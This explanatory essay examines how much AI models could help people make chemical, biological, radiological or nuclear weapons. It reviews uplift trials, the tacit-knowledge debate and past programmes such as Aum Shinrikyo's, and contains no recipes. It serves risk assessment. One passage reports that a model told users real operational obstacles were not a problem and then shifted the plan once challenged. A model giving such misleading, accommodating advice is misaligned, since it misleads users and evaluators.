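# How hard dangerous chemical synthesis is in practice, and what this means for AI uplift in CBRN risk

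## What uplift means and why practical difficulty matters

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons can kill or injure people in large numbers. Making one takes knowledge, materials, equipment, practical skill and time. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, supply knowledge cheaply to anyone who asks. Governments and AI developers therefore worry that a model could help someone make a weapon they could not have made alone. Researchers call that extra ability "uplift". Its size depends heavily on how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of information.

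The results so far are hard to reconcile. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to an essay from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on written and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%, often near or above the level of human experts. Yet in the largest public laboratory trial, run in mid-2025, 5.2% of novices with models finished the core work, against 6.6% of novices with only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). So few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. Even so, the result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters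 who had made predictions about it.

### The weapons and the stages of making them

The four classes differ in how they do harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led study, gives definitions that most specialists would recognise. A chemical weapon uses a toxic chemical to injure or kill through its effect on the body. A biological weapon uses a living organism, or a toxin from one, to cause disease or death. A radiological weapon exposes people or places to harmful radiation without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon releases the energy of fission or fusion as blast, heat and radiation. The harmful substance or organism in any of them is called the weapons agent, a term unrelated to "AI agents".

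Anyone trying to make and use such a weapon generally has to obtain materials, produce the weapons agent, prepare it for use and deliver it, while avoiding detection throughout. Some stages matter more for some classes of weapon than others, and researchers sometimes divide the stages differently. For instance, Gupta and colleagues' nuclear exercise had no production stage and covered only acquiring and moving material.

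An attempt fails if any stage fails, so help with one stage may do little if another still stops most people. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which covers the models' abilities and risks, describes the processes its tests address as "prone to failure", demanding in both knowledge and skill, and often full of bottlenecks. Anthropic therefore tests whether a model can help someone complete a long series of tasks, and gives less weight to whether it can produce one alarming answer.

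### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with an AI model and what the same person would have achieved without it. If a model correctly answers a question on a dangerous subject, but the person would have found the same answer in a library that afternoon, the only uplift is the few hours saved. One person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without the model, so the better studies randomly assign people to a group with the model or a group without it and compare the groups' average results.

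Even then, there is more than one way to state the gap. Going from 5% to 17% is a gain of 12 percentage points, or a risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it) of about 3.4. The headline figure in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is 4.16, but this is an odds ratio, which is always further from 1 than the risk ratio for the same two success rates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in human capability or performance that comes from access to AI. It avoids the colloquial label for studies of such changes because the label specifies "neither the study design, the estimand, nor the direction of effect". The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. A claim about uplift is hard to interpret unless it states what the comparison was, who the users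 were and what counted as success.

The baseline is what the comparison group can use. Hong and colleagues gave theirs search engines, online textbooks, videos and read-only access to forums, and blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. This isolates the effect of the models well, but it is less realistic for late 2026, when ordinary searches include AI summaries and anyone can download a capable model. Developers also disagree on the baseline. Under its safety framework, Amazon compares a model with other publicly available research or tools, while Meta's framework, as tabulated by Gupta and colleagues, explicitly includes existing AI in the baseline.

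The choice of baseline can determine how much uplift a model appears to give. If a new model is slightly better than one that is already free to download, its uplift could be large compared with a search engine and close to zero compared with the older model, and both figures would be correct. A company deciding whether to release the new model needs the comparison with the older one, because it shows what the release adds. A government that wants to know how much the danger has grown since chatbots appeared needs the comparison with no AI at all.

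Most studies test novices, people with little or no training in the relevant science, but the limits on prior experience vary. Hong and colleagues accepted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques, half of whom came from biological fields of study. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant subject for every class except nuclear, and for chemistry and biology they excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. They left out people with no training because they could not act on a model's guidance, and experts because they can already do much of the work, which would make uplift harder to measure.

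One of Anthropic's capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model) concerns significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. That group includes chemistry graduates, whom Gupta and colleagues' study did not cover. A higher threshold concerns novel weapons. A model would cross it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, as a precaution, and judges that it has not reached the higher one. How serious a concern a model is can therefore depend on who is using it.

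Novices have the most to learn from a model, but they do not necessarily gain the most, because they are badly placed to notice when it is wrong. In Anthropic's tests, users who did not know how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors less often and carried them forward. A trained scientist has less to learn and may need help with only one problem. A state team already has staff, money and laboratories, so it might gain time, or expertise that it could not recruit. Experts also disagree about how much models help them. Two of Anthropic's chemistry reviewers rated Claude Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero, which on Anthropic's scale means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Trials with expert teams would help to settle this, but according to METR's essay they are harder to run, because experts are harder to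 recruit and success at something new is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

The outcome measured matters at least as much as the user. A study can count correct answers, the quality of a plan, progress through the steps of a procedure, or finished work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps but did not finish more often. Results also vary between written tasks. On the long-form virology task in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models did no better than novices without them (0.534 against 0.582). All of these measures are far removed from actual harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory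 trial found a fivefold uplift. Either the fivefold or the twofold figure could loosely be reported as "uplift".

For a long time, developers were vague about how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's threshold, which is based on "material uplift", and objects that the framework never defines how much counts as material. Gupta and colleagues have since defined uplift as material when the gain is statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans that people write from scratch with the model and for plans that they revise with it. This cut-off is a convention, but setting it in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI as having no "indicative threshold" yet for concerning uplift on a new test of laboratory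 automation.

### Barriers that advice can lower

Lack of information is one barrier to making a weapon, and a model can directly help a person overcome it. It can find material scattered across many sources, select what applies, explain it at the reader's level, and suggest what went wrong after a failure. Other barriers are practical. Materials cost money, and the law restricts many of them. Equipment needs space and upkeep. Manual skill takes practice, and secrecy limits whom a person can ask, hire or buy from. A model can offer advice about all of these, but the person still has to buy the materials, practise the techniques and hide the work.

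Reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 found the model very strong at high-level planning and logistics. But they also found that it told users real operational obstacles were not a problem, then readily changed the plan when someone challenged it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly separates knowledge-based uplift from what it calls "real uplift risk". Knowledge-based uplift appears in improved written plans and protocols, while only laboratory work can reveal real uplift risk. There have been few public attempts to measure the second kind. The same divide seems to apply to professional scientists. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but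 that it helps them less in the laboratory.

High test scores probably fail to turn into finished work in part because models supply information, while laboratory work also needs skill. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the conversations that Hong and colleagues' participants had with the models, and finds that the models often gave wrong advice, some of it on a step that involved no laboratory work. Someone who saw only the final failures could easily have blamed the participants' lack of skill. The paper also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If this is right, some of what looked like a lack of skill was a lack of correct information, which newer models have already begun to provide.

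How much protection the remaining skill barrier gives is also disputed. Much of the barrier rests on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

Hong and colleagues' trial left out other barriers. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory with a stocked inventory, so the results cannot show whether a model would have helped them obtain materials or set up a workplace. They also did not have to keep the work secret. With those obstacles, fewer people in both groups would presumably have finished, but the gap between the groups could have been larger or smaller.

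### Why all the evidence is indirect

Researchers cannot run the obvious experiment, which is to ask people to make a weapon, half of them with a model and half without. International treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, and a successful participant would have produced the thing the research exists to prevent. Gupta and colleagues instead had participants write plans that nobody will carry out, and they call the resulting artificiality "an irreducible property of CBRN uplift research".

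Researchers use indirect evidence instead. Records of past weapons programmes show what real attempts involved, though nearly all of those programmes predate AI. Specialists can say where they think the difficulty lies. Laboratory trials use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require skills similar to those needed for the dangerous task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, novices tried to produce a harmless virus that laboratories use as a research tool. In planning studies, participants write a plan and experts grade it. Question sets test a model's knowledge and are easy enough to repeat for every new release. Some newer tests involve no human users. In Sequitur Research's laboratory automation test, which Turner describes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was given benign organisms to work on in a simulated laboratory.

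In each case someone has to infer the real thing from the substitute, and the inference can err in either direction. A proxy task may be easier than the dangerous one, or participants may put in less effort than a determined attacker would. METR acknowledges in its essay that trials may underestimate what models can do for people, because many participants are slow to learn how to use them. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review that is largely about the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. The gap is even larger for chemistry. Of the eleven human studies that Gupta and colleagues compare, including their own, nine are wholly or mainly about biology, including all three that took place in a laboratory.

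## Does tacit knowledge keep weapons out of reach?

The idea that people cannot write down everything they know comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He held that science depends on traditions, inherited practices and unstated judgements as well as on published methods. A scientist who follows another laboratory's method may therefore fail even if the method is correct, because its author relied on habits without noticing them.

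Other researchers later applied the idea to weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes two of them, Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Much of the argument about AI depends on whether such knowledge can be written down. If it can, a model may be able to supply it as soon as somebody does so, but if it can't, a model that works in words and pictures will have difficulty conveying it.

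### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins began studying how scientists pass on skills. His first subjects were researchers learning to build a new type of laser. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* separates three kinds of knowledge that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" had grouped together.

Relational tacit knowledge is, roughly, knowledge that people could put into words, at least a piece at a time, but haven't. A laboratory may be keeping it secret, or an expert may not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of what the laser builders learned from one another was of this kind.

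Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science could in principle describe this too, but a learner with a full description of balancing would still need to practice.

Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a society or group, and consists largely of judgements about what its members would accept. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work but cannot judge whether the finished loaf is good enough. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, Henry gives the medical example of a flowchart for diagnosing rashes, which is no use to someone who cannot already tell a rash from a bruise. Collins believes that nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he does not rule out that someone eventually will.

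The philosopher Stephen Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence for collective tacit knowledge concerns only social interaction and does not establish that there are collective facts. (This is not the Turner who writes about AI biosecurity tests.) If the objection is right, one person who spent long enough with the right practitioners might learn everything the group knows. Biosecurity writers usually use "collective" more narrowly, to mean what a team of specialists knows together but no member knows alone. This narrower version probably matters more for weapons, since an attacker does not need other scientists to approve of the result.

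Collins also observes that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person experiencing them. A researcher who succeeds only after an expert's visit cannot easily tell whether the expert supplied a forgotten detail or hands-on skill. Anyone trying to work out from a weapons programme's history what its staff lacked faces the same problem.

### What a model could supply

Relational knowledge is the easiest for a model to supply, because models learn from a vast body of text and some practitioners write down the details that published methods omit. But *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that new scientific knowledge forms mostly in conversations within closed groups of experts, which are not in models' training text. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor, and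 they chose to ignore it, largely because of things they had absorbed from their community. As a field matures, its members write down some of what was tacit, but never all of it.

Collins and Thorne make an exception for sciences in which researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress becomes solving set puzzles. In those sciences, they say, machines could contribute at the research front. Their example is molecular biology, which should worry anyone who cites Collins for reassurance about biology. Weapons work is harder to classify, because much of it is decades old and so hardly at the frontier, but the people who did it worked in closed groups and had every reason not to publish.

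Models may be able to learn tacit knowledge that experts have not written down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can learn from experts' decisions, put the knowledge behind them into words, and help transfer it to novices. The study concerns expert decisions in general, not laboratory work. The method also requires a record of what the experts did, which is unlikely to be available for a secret programme.

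Developers already test models for what they call tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of questions that only people who work in the field or have tried the procedure are supposed to be able to answer. The questions are multiple choice, so every answer can be put into words. A high score shows that a model has picked up a good deal of relational knowledge, but gives very little evidence about the somatic kind.

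A model can coach a learner in bodily skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems can now give tailored advice in real time over video and audio, and provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge. A coach watching the learner's hands can correct a mistake the learner would not have known to ask about, which a written manual cannot do. The learner still has to practise, though perhaps for less time. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, allowed that models that could understand speech and recognise objects well enough might one day acquire the equivalent of a human upbringing. Models have since moved some way in that direction.

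Machines could also do the manual work. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera calls tacit knowledge a real barrier today but not a permanent one. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose, AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. Existing automated systems are of little help to a novice because they need experts to calibrate them for each new workflow.

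A model can partly replace a team because it can answer questions from several fields. A Belfer Center paper on AI and biology goes further, saying that models and openly available biological tools can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience". But the barriers it predicts will fall are informational. A person working alone with a model has more advice but still has to do all the physical work.

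### The case that skill protects

The best-known argument about weapons and tacit knowledge concerns nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing these weapons. It concludes that if all design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would, in "an important (though qualified) sense," have been uninvented. Documents would survive, but anyone who started again would have to reinvent part of what the designers had known.

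In The Independent, the two describe how badly the first bomb's designers misjudged the work. The Manhattan Project's physicists at first thought the difficulty lay in producing the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, even advised Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought its job was too simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

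This is good evidence that brilliant people can underestimate practical work. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because someone may be able to write down the solution to a difficult engineering problem once it is found. A country also needs many other things to build a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis lists nuclear material, specialists in several fields, money, capable institutions and sites before asking how essential tacit knowledge is. When a programme lacks several of these, it is hard to tell how much each one delays it.

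In biology, where materials are easier to come by, the argument has to rest more on knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues from past programmes that success depends not only on information and expertise but also on how a programme organises and manages its work and on its social environment. She finds the same constraints in large state programmes, in smaller ones and in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy makes them worse, because people who must hide their work cannot share knowledge freely. Kathleen Vogel, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson have also argued that tacit knowledge matters for biological weapons.

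Ben Ouagrham-Gormley based much of her account on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that leading civilian virologists at one Soviet centre needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American scientists, who started without such teachers, told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. She adds that skill with one organism transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails with one and switches has to start learning again.

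She also describes asking former weapons scientists whether terrorists could repeat their work. They first said it would be easy. She then asked them to go through the process stage by stage, and at each stage they thought of something else the terrorists would need to know. By the end they had changed their minds. Experts may well forget how much they once had to learn. But a long list of requirements makes almost any project sound daunting, and the scientists may have been picturing a weapon that met military standards. A group that would settle for much less might not need everything on the list.

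Her more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies the argument to AI. She writes that since the 1980s, people have expected each new biological technology to remove the need for expertise. They said this about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and now say it about AI. In her view, the main obstacles were always building up tacit knowledge, fitting the stages of a programme together, and adapting methods to local conditions, rather than access to technology.

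Past false alarms give only limited reason to be sceptical of the next warning. Few people have tried to make biological weapons, so we can learn little from the absence of successful attacks about how much easier each technology made the work. In ordinary biology, new tools clearly have let people with less training do more. Unlike earlier technologies such as CRISPR, a language model can also answer a beginner's questions and suggest why an experiment failed. This matters for her argument because mentors do both, and she says novices lack access to mentors.

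### The case that it does not

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey dispute the premise in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND. They say that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their argument has two parts, one about a person and one about models.

Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb, had no formal scientific training and no teacher, yet he carried out complex chemical work using information from the internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a sympathetic account of Brent and McKelvey's paper, explains that they consider this work more complex than the laboratory techniques for handling animal viruses. They reason that a motivated person could therefore teach himself those techniques too.

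They then break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could put the guidance needed for each into words. They discussed one virology test case with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude from this that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. All three models are far behind those of late 2026, so if the conclusion was right then, it applies more strongly now.

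The weak point is the step from accurate guidance to a finished result. A dialogue can show that a model gives correct guidance, but testing whether that guidance is enough requires a person to use it in a laboratory. Few novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues finished the core work even with a model, although wrong advice may explain some of the failures. Brent and McKelvey's case is also more persuasive about relational knowledge than about other kinds of tacit knowledge. On their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone expresses it in words, so a model that can explain more reduces the amount of tacit knowledge without improving anyone's manual skill.

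Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this argument in her article without naming the RAND paper. She objects to analysts who define tacit knowledge narrowly, as "verbalizable techniques or laboratory tips" that better tools can turn into instructions. She accepts that some of it is like that, but argues that people also have skills they are unaware of, which others can learn only by working beside them for a long time, and that teams and organisations have knowledge that is lost when they break up. Users without a grounding in the field cannot tell when a model is wrong, and even perfect instructions do not give them the skill to adapt a method to their own laboratory.

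Her criticism seriously weakens the claim that a model could talk a complete beginner through everything. It applies less to someone with ordinary scientific training, who can spot some of the errors and already has some of the skill. It also relies on examples from large programmes, and an individual might not need the kind of knowledge that an organisation of thousands needs to function. She would reply that an individual also has to manage every stage alone.

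Jia and colleagues, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, accept that tacit knowledge exists and ask which parts of it stop people. They rank skills by how long a novice needs to acquire them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Running a procedure reliably, or recognising common problems, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that treating all these skills as a single barrier makes the easy ones look as difficult as the hard ones.

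Jia and colleagues support the claim that basic skills are within reach by citing how many people have them. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students compete each year to engineer biological systems at iGEM, an international competition. Training materials are widely available, and many procedures tolerate some error. They conclude that relying on inexperience is a weak security strategy, because they believe a person with foundational skills can cause harm without expert judgement.

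Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio agree that expert judgement takes years to develop and usually requires a mentor, but they disagree about whether an attacker needs it. She is considering a complete weapon, built by a team, with every stage working. SecureBio's essay concentrates on laboratory procedures for producing pathogens, and she criticises current assessments for this focus on the early stages. The laboratory stage could be easy and the whole project still hard, but an easy laboratory stage would matter if that stage used to stop most people.

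SecureBio's figures also come from a favourable setting, where students have teachers, working equipment and legal supplies, and can ask for help openly. But the figures do show that a very large number of people already have basic laboratory skills, which studies of novices can miss. For these people, the relevant question is whether a model can supply the judgement they lack.

### What one success or one failure can prove

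Breivik's case proves that a formal education was not strictly necessary for what he did. It does not show that doing it was easy, because people who try and give up rarely come to anyone's attention, and nobody knows how many have tried. One success in three attempts would suggest a much lower barrier than one in three hundred.

A high barrier can still leave a serious risk if enough people try. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Ten independent attempts would give roughly a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred would give about 63%. AI could therefore increase the risk by encouraging more people to try, even if it didn't improve each person's chances.

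According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Breivik's notes show that, besides following instructions, he had to make choices that depended on his circumstances and repeatedly work through unexpected problems. He seems to have built up tacit knowledge himself, by trial and error. His case is strong evidence against the view that only a mentor can pass on practical skill, but much weaker evidence that the skill consists of things a model could have told him.

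The case also predates chatbots, so it cannot show uplift from AI. If a determined person could learn enough from the internet alone, the barrier was already lower than many people assumed, even without AI. SecureBio's essay doesn't show uplift either, because it leaves the effect of AI to a later instalment. Someone could accept everything in it and still think that AI adds little, because the people in question could have learned the basics anyway.

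Failures are just as hard to interpret. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, treats Aum Shinrikyo as instructive because the cult had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. The attack fell far short of mass destruction, but a private group did make a chemical weapon and kill people with it, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the standard.

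We also can't infer the cause from the outcome. Olvera attributes the failure of a separate biological attack by the cult to a lack of specific practical experience. A reader who has worked with DNA commented that the essay slightly exaggerates the role of tacit knowledge, and blamed freakish incompetence that other groups might not repeat. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add organisation and secrecy. The explanation matters for AI uplift because a model might supply a missing technique, and might even warn a careless user about a mistake, but it would have more trouble repairing a dysfunctional organisation or persuading a leader to listen to bad news.

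A failure is more informative when a later change reverses it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet plant that had extensive protocols and samples for a weapon designed elsewhere, but could not produce it until scientists from the original institute came to work alongside the staff. The documents had not changed, so the visitors must have brought something the documents lacked. The case does not show what kind of knowledge that was. Much of it could have been relational, meaning answers to questions that the protocols' writers had not thought to address. If so, a model that had learned those answers might have replaced some of the visitors' help. Even with that help, the plant needed three more years to adapt the method to its own conditions.

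People's positions on tacit knowledge may track their interests, partly because the evidence is so open to interpretation. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, observes that the content and significance of tacit knowledge are always open to debate, and that disagreement over them "parallels social interests". Weapons designers who want to keep their laboratories funded have a reason to stress how much only they know, while organisations that build tests of dangerous AI capabilities have a reason to stress how much a model could replace. Either group could still be right, but these interests are a reason to prefer evidence that does not depend on anyone's general impression of how hard the work is.

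The two sides want different evidence. Brent and McKelvey call for benchmarks that test whether models can guide users through each element of a successful project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe scientists who use AI in real experiments, and record where they get stuck and how they recover. A benchmark is quicker to repeat for every new model, but it will miss the cases the tacit knowledge argument is about, where the model gives a correct instruction and the person still cannot carry it out.

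## What past weapons programmes show about difficulty

Past weapons programmes are the only evidence about people who tried to make these weapons. They are best read like medical case reports. A detailed account of one case can prove that something is possible and suggest why it happened, but it has no comparison group, and the cases that get written up tend to be unusual.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented private programme belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack. Much of the public knowledge about it comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The study drew on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, and a second edition in 2012 added new analysis. According to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, apparently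 nobody had questioned key members in detail about the biological programme before. The Japanese authorities had been more interested in the chemical programme because it had caused casualties.

Aum began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its total membership at about 50,000, mostly in Russia, and its assets at more than $1 billion. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and eventually decided that his followers should hasten it. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

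Only about a dozen people, Asahara's inner circle, carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for. The head of the biological programme had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and then did doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that the biological work cost about $10 million over six years.

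That work harmed nobody, as far as anyone can tell. In 1990 the cult released what it had made at several sites, including the parliament building and an airport, and the authorities did not notice. Later that year police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but the cult thought a raid was imminent and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It resumed the biological work in 1992 and attacked again in 1993, again with no known harm. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

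The cult had pursued chemical weapons in parallel, and these eventually became its main focus. In 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill the judges in a legal dispute. The judges survived, but the attack killed seven people in the neighbourhood, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* (other counts give eight). The Tokyo subway attack the next year killed 13 people, and up to 6,000 sought medical treatment. These were terrible crimes, but they fell far short of the cult's aim of bringing about the end of the world.

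Some of the shortfall clearly came from the way the cult ran itself rather than from the difficulty of the task. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) describes senior leaders who did much of the daily work, down to driving the trucks, and who exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. The need for secrecy also disrupted the work. Danzig's team called the police pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", yet occasional police action made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times.

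Bleek thinks that the cult's biological programme failed about as much because of bungling as because of the inherent difficulty. He also argues that if the cult had solved the problem most likely to have stopped it, several others would have remained. One good answer from a model would therefore not have rescued the programme. A model that the cult could consult for six years might have given many good answers, but we can't tell from this case how far those would have taken it.

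Aum partly made up for its incompetence by being persistent. It failed for years, but it suffered few consequences and kept trying. Danzig compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless. An AI model that helped groups understand each failure faster would presumably help persistent groups more than those that give up early, though we can't tell from historical cases how large the effect would be.

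### Danzig's contrast between chemistry and biology

At the study's launch, Danzig attributed Aum's mixed results to a difference between biology and chemistry. He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", because the work is already familiar. Fox News' *Study* quotes the study's rule of thumb that chemists need weeks and biologists need months.

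The best laboratory trials of AI uplift are in biology, where Danzig would expect advice to help least. If the contrast holds, written guidance would take a trained person further in chemistry, but that person might not need a model to find it.

Aum only weakly supports the contrast between chemistry and biology, because its two programmes also differed in how well their lead scientists' training fit the work. The cult's leading chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and was working within his field, while the head of the biological programme was, as Danzig pointed out, a virologist working with bacteria. The chemical programme would probably have done better even if chemistry and biology were equally hard. To separate the effect of expertise from that of difficulty, we would need a group with a suitable bacteriologist and an unsuitable chemist, and there is no such group on record.

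Bleek knows of only two efforts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum's, and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. Aum was rich but lacked the right experience, and its biological weapons killed no one. The letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a researcher in the US government's own biodefence programme had sent them alone. This fits the view that specific experience counts for more than money. It fits less well with the idea that biology is out of reach for a small operation, but two cases cannot settle either point.

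The two sides of the contrast are also judged by different standards. Aum's chemical programme counts as a success because it killed about 20 people. Measured against the cult's ambitions, it also failed, though less completely. The rule of thumb does not describe Aum's own experience, since its chemists had trained staff, money and a production site and still took years, with interruptions, to carry out the Tokyo attack. Danzig and his colleagues presumably meant the time a competent group would need without interruptions, which is a judgement by well-informed people rather than something Aum demonstrated.

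The phrase "appropriately trained" may be the most useful part of Danzig's remark, which was about chemists. The Aum case does not show what a person without chemical training could do with the same written procedure, because the cult did not give the work to such a person.

### State programmes

Governments have had far more money and staff than any cult, but their biological weapons programmes still tended to disappoint them. The figures below come from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which compares several of these programmes. The costs are from different decades, so they are only roughly comparable.

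| Biological programme | Duration | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Several working weapons; research on engineered organisms stayed exploratory |
| American | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraqi | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Weapons that would have worked badly |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No known casualties |

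She reads these results as evidence that money and materials do not lead to success. The table supports a milder claim, because the programme that spent the most, over the longest period, also produced the most, so resources evidently mattered. But the programmes achieved little for what they spent, and she attributes much of the waste to how governments organised the work.

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people, possibly at hundreds of sites. In the book review *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Lynn Eden summarises how rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy held it back. Staff learned to follow the "correct" procedure whether or not it solved the problem, and some faked results. Eden notes that the Soviet Union still made biological agents by the ton after signing the 1972 treaty banning them.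 An assessment that focuses on the programme's inefficiency can easily miss that it was also very dangerous.

The American programme had different problems. No single body managed it, its parts coordinated badly, and officials reorganised it repeatedly. Continuity matters in this kind of work because skills fade when unused. The programme was also a low priority for most of its life. It was legal throughout, and the United States did not have to hide its existence from treaty partners as the Soviet Union later did, so secrecy cannot fully explain poor results.

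The American biological weapons programme is hard to use as a measure of difficulty because it was a low priority. A government that badly wanted these weapons would have funded them steadily and put someone in charge. The small arsenal came from a modest and distracted effort, so it doesn't show what the United States could have built with a serious one.

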